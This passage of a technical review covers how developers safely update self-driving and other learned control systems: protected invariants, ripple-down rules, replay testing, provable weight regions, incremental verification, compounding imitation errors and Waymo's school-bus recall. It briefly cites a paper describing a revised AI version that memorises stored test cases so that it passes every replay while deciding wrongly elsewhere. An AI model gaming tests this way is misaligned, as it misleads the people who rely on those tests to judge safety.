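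The revision process should not be able to change some limits. A protected invariant is a condition that must hold after every revision, such as a maximum speed close to people. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) applies this principle to systems for engineering simulation and space operations. Learned components may propose actions, but a separate rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits and blocks any violation, whatever the action's other merits. A rule-learning method that maximises a score needs the same restriction, since it would otherwise accept a few more missed hazards in return for many fewer false alarms.

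An invariant still depends on its predicates. The rule "Never exceed 20 km/h within three metres of a pedestrian" does not protect a person whom the retrained network classifies as a cyclist. Developers therefore have to protect the definitions of the predicates as well as the text of the rule.

### Ripple-down rules and the replay of past cases

Solvers show whether the rules fit together, but not whether they lead to sensible actions. For that, developers replay earlier cases through the revised rules. Ripple-down rules build this replay into the editing process. Researchers in Sydney developed the method around 1990, after they had struggled to maintain an expert system for diagnosing thyroid disease. (An expert system imitates a specialist's decisions with a large set of rules.)

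The expert never rewrites an existing rule. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert attaches an exception to the rule that produced the error and stores the case with it. The condition for the exception must distinguish the new case from the stored case that justified the earlier rule. In driving, a sequence of corrections might run as follows:

1. A car hits a brick. An expert adds the rule "stop for an object in the lane" and stores the brick as its case.
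2. The car later stops for a drifting plastic bag. The expert proposes the exception "unless the object is less than 30 cm tall".
3. The system compares this condition with the stored case. The brick is also less than 30 cm tall, so the car would hit it again, and the system rejects the exception.
4. The expert proposes "unless the object drifts with the wind". The brick does not drift, so the system accepts the exception and stores the bag with it.
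5. A ball blows into the road, and the car does not stop, although a child might run after it. The expert adds "but stop for a ball" beneath the exception for drifting objects.

Each correction affects only cases that would have reached the rule it corrects, which limits side effects. The stored cases also record why each rule was added, the kind of information that the developers of TCAS had lost.

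The stored cases protect only against errors they cover. In step 4, nothing prevented the error with the ball, because no stored case contained a ball. For a system with a perception network, developers should also store the raw sensor recordings. If they store only "object, 10 cm tall, not drifting", the replay tests the new rules with the old network's predicates and cannot reveal whether those predicates mean something different in the new network.

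Repeated replay also becomes less reliable if developers see the results and keep revising until every stored case passes, because the rules gradually adapt to those cases. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes the extreme, in which a new version copies the correct decision on every stored case, and so would pass every replay, but makes the wrong decision on everything else.

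Fresh test cases prevent this memorisation, but chance errors still accumulate. If a faulty revision has a 5 per cent chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of 12 faulty revisions passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Sun and colleagues therefore generate new simulated cases for every revision and make the test stricter each time. Apart from a small reserve, the permitted risk of wrongly approving revision number r is

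total permitted risk × 6 ÷ (π² × r²)

These amounts never add up to more than the total, however many revisions follow. With a total of 0.5 per cent, the first revision may use about 0.30 per cent, the second 0.08 per cent and the tenth 0.003 per cent. The number of simulated cases needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the revision number.

They tried this on two programs that analyse data, one for drug studies and one for product trials, with a language model proposing ten successive revisions. When no effect existed, the programs were supposed to report one at most 5 per cent of the time. Without the new procedure, that error rate reached 9.8 per cent in one program and 18.3 per cent in the other. With it, the rate never exceeded 4.5 per cent, and the programs had 82 and 96 per cent of the ability to detect real effects that an ideal choice of revisions would have given them. The guarantee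 covers only the kinds of situation that the simulator generates, which is a severe restriction for driving. Developers can still adopt the procedure's two underlying practices of using new cases for each revision and counting the revisions they have tested.

### Whether readable rules are easier to assure

Defenders of explicit rules often argue that anyone can inspect them, and Ma and colleagues offer some support for this. Ten practitioners compared the revised rules with a language model that classified the same behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the rules 4.97 for ease of understanding and the language model 3.45. For ease of modification, the ratings were 4.83 and 2.73. But the practitioners saw explanations of individual decisions in four scenarios and did not have to predict how an edit would affect a large rule base.

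The history of expert systems suggests that this is much harder. XCON, one of the best-known early successes, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Soloway and colleagues (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half the rules changed every year. That is roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it became increasingly hard to change, and the company developed a new rule language for its successor. Its engineers could read any single rule, but 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs that might interact, and some interactions involve more than two rules.

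A rule base can also be hard for almost everyone to understand, even if it is readable in principle. A specialist quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode" of TCAS and that the industry has to rely on them for changes. Industry experts have since agreed to move to a different decision-making structure.

Even two rules that each pass a separate review can break a limit when used together. Sun and colleagues give an example with two statistical tests, each of which wrongly reports an effect about 5 per cent of the time. A program that runs the second test whenever the first finds no effect wrongly reports one 5.87 per cent of the time, which exceeds a 5 per cent limit that each test roughly meets alone.

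Readable rules help most when reviewers assess a single edit, which they can question and reverse on its own. Evidence about the whole rule base has to come from solvers, replays and comparisons with the baseline. This evidence is easier to obtain when the rule base is small, so deleting obsolete rules is itself a safety measure. Engineers can delete a rule with some confidence if they still have the case that justified it and can show that the remaining rules handle that case correctly.

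## Proving that an update keeps a required property

Replaying old cases shows only how an updated system handles those cases, and the usual remedies for forgetting, such as elastic weight consolidation, offer no guarantees. A formal proof can cover every case of a stated kind, including untested ones. But an ordinary proof about a neural network applies to one exact set of weights, so each retraining requires a new proof, which can take days of processor time even for a tiny network. Developers would therefore like to prove once that every permitted set of new weights meets the requirement, or at least to reuse part of the old proof.

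### A safe region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove the requirement for a whole region of weights before retraining starts. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region that contains the network's current weights and in which every set of weights meets the requirement. A region T qualifies if, for every set of weights θ in T,

average of φ(θ, x, y) over the operating conditions ≤ δ

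Here φ measures the error of a network with weights θ on input x, whose correct answer is y, and δ is the largest acceptable average error. In the experiments, the average error is one minus the accuracy, so δ = 0.1 means the network must be right at least 90 per cent of the time.

Developers can then retrain by any method and on any data, as long as the new weights stay inside the region. Even poisoned training data cannot make the network violate the requirement under that condition, although it could still introduce a weakness that the requirement does not cover. The definition does not guarantee that the network will learn anything. A region containing only the current weights satisfies it but allows no updates, so developers need a large region.

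### An example with two weights

Suppose a model calculates a score as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the case (1, 2) must score at least 1. Both weights start at 1, so the case scores 3. If each weight may move by up to h in either direction, the lowest possible score is

(1 − h) × 1 + (1 − h) × 2 = 3 − 3h

This is at least 1 when h is at most 2/3, so the box in which both weights lie between 0.333 and 1.667 is a locally invariant domain.

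Now suppose retraining proposes the weights (0.2, 0.5). The first weight is below its lower limit, so the method raises it to 0.333 and leaves the second unchanged. This step, called projection, moves every weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. The new weights, (0.333, 0.5), score 1.333. But the original proposal would have scored 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, which already met the requirement, so the method changed it unnecessarily.

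This happens because the requirement allows any weights for which w₁ + 2w₂ is at least 1, and the edge of that area is a slanted line. No box can fill the area, so every box leaves out some good updates, and its shape determines which ones. The table compares the square box with a wider one, which lets w₁ move by 1 and w₂ by 0.5.

| Proposed weights | Score | Square box | Wider box |
|---|---|---|---|
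| (0.2, 0.5) | 1.2 (passes) | Moved to (0.333, 0.5) | Accepted |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 1.7 (passes) | Accepted | Moved to (0.9, 0.5) |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 (fails) | Moved to (0.333, 0.333) | Moved to (0.1, 0.5) |

Both boxes correct the bad update, and each also changes one good update that the other accepts.

### Computing the box for a real network

In a network with several layers, interval arithmetic replaces the sum above. It starts with a range for each weight and calculates, layer by layer, the range that every value in the network could take, ending with the lowest and highest possible score for each class. An example counts as correct only if the lowest score of the right class is above the highest score of every other class. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

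The calculation treats each example separately, so it also produces a list of examples that the model will still get right after any permitted update. This is more useful than a guarantee about average performance, because improvements elsewhere could offset new errors on pedestrians in the average. Developers could require that certain recorded near misses appear on the list.

To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to maximise

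size of the box + λ × (δ − worst-case average error)

The search alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting λ, a penalty that grows while the worst-case error is above δ and shrinks when it is below. Because accuracy changes in jumps, it doesn't show which direction to adjust in, so the search uses the probability that the network assigns to the right class. A final check uses the actual accuracy.

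Boxes from early in the search left more room to learn the next task than the largest box did. The search enlarged the box by widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that affect it most stayed almost fixed. The method therefore saves several boxes and lets developers choose, for example, the one in which the model does best on the new task.

For a series of updates, the method calculates a box for each task and keeps the weights inside all of them. If the two-weight example also required the case (2, 1) to score at most 4, its highest possible score, 3 + 3h, could not exceed 4, so h could be at most 1/3. Both weights would then have to stay between 0.667 and 1.333. Each new requirement can shrink this shared region but never enlarge it. Developers who have kept some of the old data can avoid this by calculating a new box around the current weights within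 which all the requirements hold.

### From a sample to a general claim

The definition refers to all operating conditions, but developers have only a sample of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore require a safety margin:

worst-case error in the sample ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10 per cent requires a worst-case error of at most 6.1 per cent in the sample. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.2 points.

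This formula is poorly suited to rare, dangerous failures. It would require about 150 million examples without a single error to guarantee fewer than one error in 10,000. A standard calculation for samples with no errors would require about 30,000, which is still a lot of encounters with, for example, people in wheelchairs at night.

The examples must also be independent random draws from the operating conditions, and they must not have been used to construct the box. A sample with extra difficult cases is not random, though it could support a separate guarantee about those cases.

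### How much the network can still learn

The main experiments used handwritten digits, divided into five tasks of two digits each, and a small network with two convolutional layers and an output layer. When the network had to distinguish all the digits it had been trained on so far, its accuracy fell with each new task but remained competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee.

In a separate test with two tasks, an ordinary box was so restrictive that the network reached an average accuracy of only 20 per cent on the second task. Freezing the 5 per cent of weights that mattered most to the first task, and then calculating the box for the others, raised this to 39 per cent. Using a sample of data from the second task to choose which weights to leave free gave the best result, 73 per cent, with 82.5 per cent of the weights frozen. Individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations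 of 15 to 25 percentage points. A developer who is retraining after an incident could use this last method, because they already have data on the new hazard.

The computing cost was modest. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to calculate the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

Depth is a bigger obstacle, because interval arithmetic becomes less precise with every layer. Suppose a value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later layer subtracts it from itself. The answer is 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate, so the final ranges stay narrow only if the early layers' parameters can barely change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues retrained only the last part of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. In their tests on hate speech and on sentiment analysis in several languages,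 they likewise updated a single layer on top of a frozen language model.

### Control policies that avoid known hazards

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to control policies, which are networks that choose actions. It checks every situation in which at least one action is unsafe, because an updated policy acts differently and can get into situations that a sample of past ones would miss. Engineers have to supply a function that labels each action in each situation as safe or unsafe.

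For every such situation, the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions must be above

M ÷ (1 + M)

where M is the largest number of safe actions available in any of them. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. The likelier of the two must then have a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions share less than 1/3. A policy that always picks its likeliest action therefore picks a safe one. Interval arithmetic finds a box of weights in which this holds everywhere, and the training algorithm projects the weights back into the box after each step.

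The tests used simple grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, a policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons had to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. It trained on one map and then on another with the holes in different places. The table gives averages over repeated training runs.

| Map and method | Dangerous positions handled safely, old map | Routes without a fall, old map | Goal reached, new map |
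|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, ordinary retraining | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

On the small map, ordinary retraining left the policy safe in 88 per cent of dangerous positions, yet 90 per cent of its routes ended in a fall, because one wrong decision on the usual route is enough to cause one. In a second game, which had poisoned apples and used networks with layers of 256 neurons, every method avoided the poison on the routes it took. But the policies without a guarantee would have chosen wrongly in 7 per cent of the dangerous positions, and testing them on the usual route would not have revealed this.

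The guarantee covers only the holes on the old map, so the policy can still fall into new ones while it learns. It also requires a finite list of situations, whereas a car's position and speed vary continuously. Finally, an action counts as unsafe only if harm could follow at the next step. If a car needs 18 metres to stop, a collision can become unavoidable many steps before it happens, so engineers would have to label as unsafe every action after which the car could no longer stop in time.

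### Repairing first and proving afterwards

A box limits how far the weights can move, which makes it harder to repair a controller substantially. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) let the weights move freely and check the result afterwards. They divide the possible starting conditions into regions and run a verifier on each. If a region passes, the controller provably succeeds from every starting point in it. A region may not pass because the controller is at fault or because the verifier's approximations are too coarse.

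The repair algorithm makes small random changes to the weights and tends to keep those that help in the failing regions. It rejects any change that causes a failure at any of the 100 starting points sampled from each protected region. At the end, the verifier checks every region again.

The first test used an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its controller had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The second test used Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to get out of a valley. The controller for that test had two layers of 16 neurons.

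| | Underwater vehicle (2,000 regions) | Mountain Car (900 regions) |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe before repair | 141 | 366 |
| Failures found before repair | 896 | 523 |
| Repaired, with protection | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Repaired, without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
| Proofs lost, with protection | 0 | 0 |
| Proofs lost, without protection | 9 | 29 |
| Proved safe after protected repair | 173 | 469 |

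Protection had no drawback in the underwater test, but in Mountain Car it left 66 more regions unrepaired than repair without protection. A cautious developer would probably accept that, because the unprotected repair left 29 previously reliable regions without a proof.

"Repaired" means only that the controller succeeded from all 100 sampled starting points. For the underwater vehicle, 730 regions met that standard, but the number with a proof rose by just 32. Most of the 2,000 regions ended up with neither a known failure nor a proof. The method cannot guarantee in advance that every protected region will pass the final check, although all of them did in these tests.

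That final check takes a lot of computation. For a network with 32 hidden neurons, verifying one Mountain Car region took 33 minutes on average, so checking all 900 regions needs about 490 processor-hours.

### Reusing an earlier proof

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that speeds up repeated checks by reusing the structure of the old proof. IVAN works with networks whose neurons output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on. A verifier first approximates all the neurons. If the result is too imprecise to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one in which a chosen neuron's input is negative and one in which it is not. It keeps splitting until it proves every case or finds a real violation.

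Much of the work is finding splits that help. In a small worked example, the original proof took nine checks, four of which were inconclusive and led to further splits. For the updated network, IVAN can start with the five final cases. If it also removes splits that contributed little, it needs only three checks.

The tool still checks every case on the new weights, so reusing the old splits cannot make the proof wrong. If the update has changed the network too much for those splits to help, the proof takes longer.

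Ugare and colleagues tested networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying the updated network from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The updates rounded the networks' weights to 16 or 8 bits, which developers do to make a network smaller and faster. A rounded network needs its own check because a proof about the unrounded network does not cover the version that runs in the vehicle.

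Larger changes reduced the benefit. When the researchers altered every weight at random by 2 per cent, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as a new proof. At 10 per cent, it was slower than a new proof for four of the five networks. The researchers expect fine-tuning to change a network less than the 2 per cent test did, but they did not retrain any network on new data in these experiments.

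For changes to the last layer alone, they also prove how far the weights can move before the old proof needs any new splits. In the simplest case,

largest change = margin of the proof ÷ largest signal entering the layer

where the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. If the old proof succeeded with a margin of 2 and the incoming signal never exceeds 10, a change of up to 0.2 is safe. This is a locally invariant domain in the shape of a ball, which developers can calculate from a proof they already have.

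Sometimes the requirement changes while the network stays the same, for instance when engineers revise a rule that uses the network's output. For this situation, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of cases it has ruled out while proving one property, then skips them in later proofs wherever they are still impossible.

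### Keeping the released file unchanged

*In-Cell Learning* also confines weights to a box, but it does this to keep the released model recoverable rather than to preserve the model's behaviour. Developers often save memory by storing each weight of a language model as one of 16 values, multiplied by a shared scale. If three neighbouring values are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, any number between 0.5 and 0.7 rounds to 0.6. The method lets a weight released as 0.6 move within that interval, perhaps to 0.66, and stores the difference of 0.06 in a separate file. Rounding the weights in use gives back the released values, and deleting the separate file restores the released model exactly.

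The researchers added 83 to 99 per cent of a collection of new facts to published models this way. In their largest run, all 24 billion weights concerned still rounded to their original values. In two long sequences of updates, one weight in 1.4 billion left its interval.

The model that answers questions does change, and the researchers say that earlier validation does not carry over to it. Over one full cycle of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 points, with 8.2 of those lost after the first task. In another run, training had gone badly wrong, and the model was still useless after every weight was moved back into its interval. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2 million, whereas a working model in the same study scored 11 on one set of texts and 29 on another.

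The intervals also fill up, so the operator eventually has to round the weights again and issue a new version. Doing so changed between 1 and 35 per cent of the stored values. A safety assessor gets an exact record of what changed and a reliable way to undo it, but still needs separate evidence for the updated model.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof needs a mathematical statement of the requirement, and nobody can write a formula that identifies pedestrians from pixels. Researchers therefore use labelled examples or prove something narrower. For one image classifier that Ugare and colleagues tested, the property covered images in which no pixel differed from a given picture by more than 0.8 per cent of the brightness range, so a similar property for a picture of a pedestrian would not cover the same pedestrian a step further to the left.

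A requirement can also miss something that the rules depend on. In the screw-robot example, an update could keep every thread reading correct but raise the network's confidence past the planner's threshold. Developers could add limits on confidence to the requirement, but only if they realise that the rule depends on confidence.

Guarantees based on past data do not extend to new hazards. If the sample contains no closed construction zones, the network may handle them badly before and after the update without violating the guarantee. The guarantee may even make these zones harder to learn, because the box may hold fixed the weights that would have to change to recognise cones. It also preserves wrong behaviour if the sample's labels are wrong.

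Network size still severely limits these proofs. The controllers in these studies had between 32 and 512 hidden neurons, and the largest network that Ugare and colleagues verified had fewer than 10,000. Splitting each of just 300 neurons into two cases gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits, so verifiers depend on handling most neurons without splitting them. Restricting updates to the last layer makes the problem manageable but limits what the network can learn, as with the frozen lidar detector.

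Proving a property of one component does not prove that the whole system is safe. The car with the lowered braking threshold became dangerous because its distance estimates improved, and no proof about their accuracy would have prevented that. Lu and colleagues come closer to a system-level result because they verify the controller together with the vehicle's motion, but they assume negligible measurement noise. Developers still need tests and statistical evidence for the whole system.

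### Machine-written proofs for the rule engine

Proving properties of the software that applies the rules is more promising, because programmers can state exactly what it should do. For the screw robot, they might prove that the software never permits a torque above the entry in the table, stops if the entry is missing, and follows the higher-priority rule when two rules conflict. If the proof covers every possible table, reducing a limit from 0.60 to 0.55 Nm does not invalidate it. Only a change to the software's code would require a new proof.

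Language models are reducing the need for scarce experts to write such proofs. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the software verification company Galois reported that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project. In the later *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois points out that AI systems have since helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems and translated prize-winning proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It concludes that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification.

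A language model's mistakes do little harm when it writes proofs. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small, separately verified program checks the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid, so the model has to try again. Developers could therefore have a model redo the proof after every change to the engine.

The checker cannot verify that the programmers proved the right thing. For example, a proof based on GPT-4o mini's faulty rules about collisions could be valid in every step and still lead to a false conclusion about the road. People therefore have to review the theorem and its assumptions, even if they never read the proof.

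## Testing the updated system as a whole

An updated vehicle can fail even if its retrained network and its rule engine both pass their own tests. Testers of ordinary software often rerun only the tests close to a change because they assume its effects stay local. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of testing for robots that use ROS, a common software framework, concludes that this assumption does not hold for autonomous systems. These systems operate in a closed loop, so a change to one component can affect everything the sensors record afterwards.

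### How small errors compound

Testing an updated driving model on recorded drives can miss errors that build on each other, because the recordings contain only situations that the approved version got into. The updated model might choose the same action as the approved version at 999 of every 1,000 recorded moments. On the road, though, its first different action may leave the car 20 cm further to the left, with a view that no recording contains. If the model is less reliable there, it may make another error and move further away from familiar situations.

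A known result from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions, limits how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

total cost of the model ≤ total cost of the expert + T² × ε

where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the chance that the model departs from the expert's action in situations the expert encounters. With ten decisions a second, a ten-second manoeuvre has 100 steps. If ε is 0.001, the bound allows up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 extra bad steps, whereas errors that had no effect on later steps would add only 0.1. For a manoeuvre twice as long, the bound is four times as high. The square arises because an error can happen at any of T steps and, in the worst case, spoils all the steps that follow.

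The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, so it counts bad steps and does not measure how severe they are. It also requires the true value of ε, which developers can only estimate from a sample. The expert does not have to be good, so developers can treat the approved version as the expert and read the bound as a limit on how much worse an update could be. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost grows with the square of T.

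In most driving, though, a car that is slightly off course can steer back. For such cases, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of u × T × ε. Here u is the largest number of bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the error rate in situations that the model itself gets into. If u is 3, the same manoeuvre has at most 0.3 extra bad steps. Their training method, DAgger, therefore lets the model drive, asks the expert what to do in each situation the model encounters, and adds the answers to the training data. Developers should also measure the updated version's errors while it is driving, because its error rate on old recordings supports only the weaker bound.

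Later work has qualified the quadratic bound in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the performance lost by copying recorded actions need only grow in proportion to T if, among other conditions, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, one network makes the decisions at every step, and the training loss is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the expert's action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that such results do not carry over to continuous actions such as steering angles. They construct problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic model grows exponentially with T, even though the system damps small disturbances by itself. Planning several actions at a time reduced the problem in their simulations,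 and more varied expert data can prevent it. These are all worst cases, so developers have to measure how much an updated car's errors compound.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's recall of December 2025 shows how changing one part of a system can make an unchanged part malfunction. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the feature was older, but this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

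| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations related to the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule |
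| 5 to 17 November | The hotfix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

None of these events caused a collision. Waymo found the first one through its field monitoring, and it did not lead to a citation. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

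The recall report does not state that outcome feedback prompted the change to the predictions, or that the feature for priority vehicles was a hand-written rule. The case is still relevant to both kinds of update, because either can change information that another part of the system relies on.

The failure required the new predictions, the old feature and a stationary bus together, so tests of the separate parts could easily have missed it. A test of the prediction software would compare its forecasts with what other road users then did. It might count a forecast that a stopped school bus is about to move as only a small error, because the bus does eventually drive off. A test of the priority-vehicle feature with accurate predictions would have found nothing wrong, since the feature worked as before.

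The hotfix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. This was probably a better repair than restoring the old predictions, because the car now behaves correctly even if its software wrongly determines that it is blocking the bus. But the same release included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell how much the new priority contributed.

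### Further violations after the hotfix

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that five of them happened after Waymo assured the district in a 5 November letter that software updates were in place. The rollout continued until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined and said it believed its fixes were sufficient.

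An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, described in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), had a different immediate cause. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. There was no crash. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that the car waited as intended until a person gave it false information.

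In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the hotfix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The hotfix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after it was much longer. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the ten months after it, for example, most would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rates because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says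 its cars have received no school-bus citations since March.

The later incidents show that a violation can persist after one of its causes is removed. Cars have since stopped and then moved off too early elsewhere. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November 2026, after some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and others entered closed freeway lanes.

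### A test procedure, applied to the school-bus fault

Developers can test an updated system in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Run the new version on recordings of past events and compare its choices with the recorded actions.
2. Let it drive in a closed-loop simulation, where the other traffic reacts to it.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same simulated scenarios and examine every difference in outcome.
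4. Search automatically for scenarios in which the new version fails.
5. Drive the real vehicle on a test track, then on public roads.

Running the August release on a recording of a car waiting for a school bus might have revealed the fault immediately, because the software would have proposed driving on. But the recording would still have shown the view from a stationary car, so engineers could not have seen how close the car would have come to a child. They would also have needed recordings of school buses with their stop arms out. A developer who tests an August release on drives from June and July will have few of these, because most American schools close for the summer.

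A closed-loop simulation would have played out the whole manoeuvre, provided the simulated bus waited as long as a real one. Each scenario has to run many times with small variations, because a fault may appear only occasionally. If a car drives on in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten runs will miss the fault, and about 60 runs are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The simulation also has to check for failures other than collisions. None of the known events led to a collision, so a simulation that counted only collisions could have passed the August release.

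Comparing the old and new versions would probably have been the most effective test. The old version stayed behind the bus and the new one sometimes did not, so any reasonable set of school-bus scenarios would have shown the change. In a closed loop, the two cars face different situations once their actions differ, so engineers have to compare the outcomes of whole runs rather than individual moments. As with a retrained network, they also need to check more than the totals, because fewer needless stops elsewhere could hide a few new violations.

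*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) tests systems against expected relations between a change in the scenario and the system's behaviour, so developers do not have to write down the correct behaviour for every scenario in advance. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian should slow down if visibility gets worse. The method searches for a scenario, and a change to it, where the two versions violate the relation to different degrees. For the school-bus fault, a useful relation would be that adding a queue of traffic behind the bus should not make the car leave sooner. But if both versions violate a relation equally, the search finds nothing, so the hotfix could have looked like a clear improvement on the August release while both shared an older fault. Developers therefore also need to check each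 version against fixed requirements.

An automatic search could have found the fault even if nobody had thought to test school buses, but only if the simulator included buses with working stop arms and the search counted passing an extended arm as a failure. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a failure revealed by a search or a real event into a family of regression tests. It identifies the pattern that caused the failure, generates controlled variations, and checks whether each new failure has the same cause or only looks similar. For the August fault, the variations might change the bus's lane, the length of its stop, or whether another priority vehicle is waiting. After an update, engineers rerun these tests to see whether the cause has persisted, weakened or disappeared.

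Separating causes in this way helps with debugging, but it could give false reassurance about the violation itself. The event of 12 January would not belong to the August family because it began with a wrong answer from a person. A fix could pass every test in that family while cars kept driving past school buses for other reasons. Developers therefore also need to test that the car never passes a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the cause.

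None of the first four steps would have caught the January failure if the simulator left out the remote assistant or assumed the assistant was always right. The people who advise the car are part of the closed loop, so a test should also give the car wrong, late and missing answers. This would show whether a single mistaken "No" is enough to make the car drive past a bus even when its own cameras detect the bus's signals.

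Engineers could have parked a real school bus on a test track, extended its stop arm and waited. The test would have taken minutes but might not have triggered the fault if the car had plenty of room and nothing led its software to determine that the car was in the way. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, combines physical testing with simulation by driving a real truck on a real road while its software receives simulated traffic. The same technique would let engineers test many arrangements of buses and children without putting any child at risk.

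Ordinary road tests would have been a poor way to find the fault. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, they drove about 17 million miles between mid-September and the last related citation. They received one related citation per 1.4 million miles, so a 100,000-mile road test would have had about a 7 per cent chance of producing one. The test would have been more likely to show the behaviour itself, since not every event led to a citation. Road driving is still necessary because it can reveal problems that nobody put into the simulator. Waymo argues that driving without a human in the car exposes situations that simulations might "smooth over".

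### How developers measure a simulator's realism

Three of the five steps depend on a simulator, so their results are reliable only to the extent that the vehicle behaves the same way in simulation as it would on the road. Simulated images that look convincing to a person can still mislead the software.

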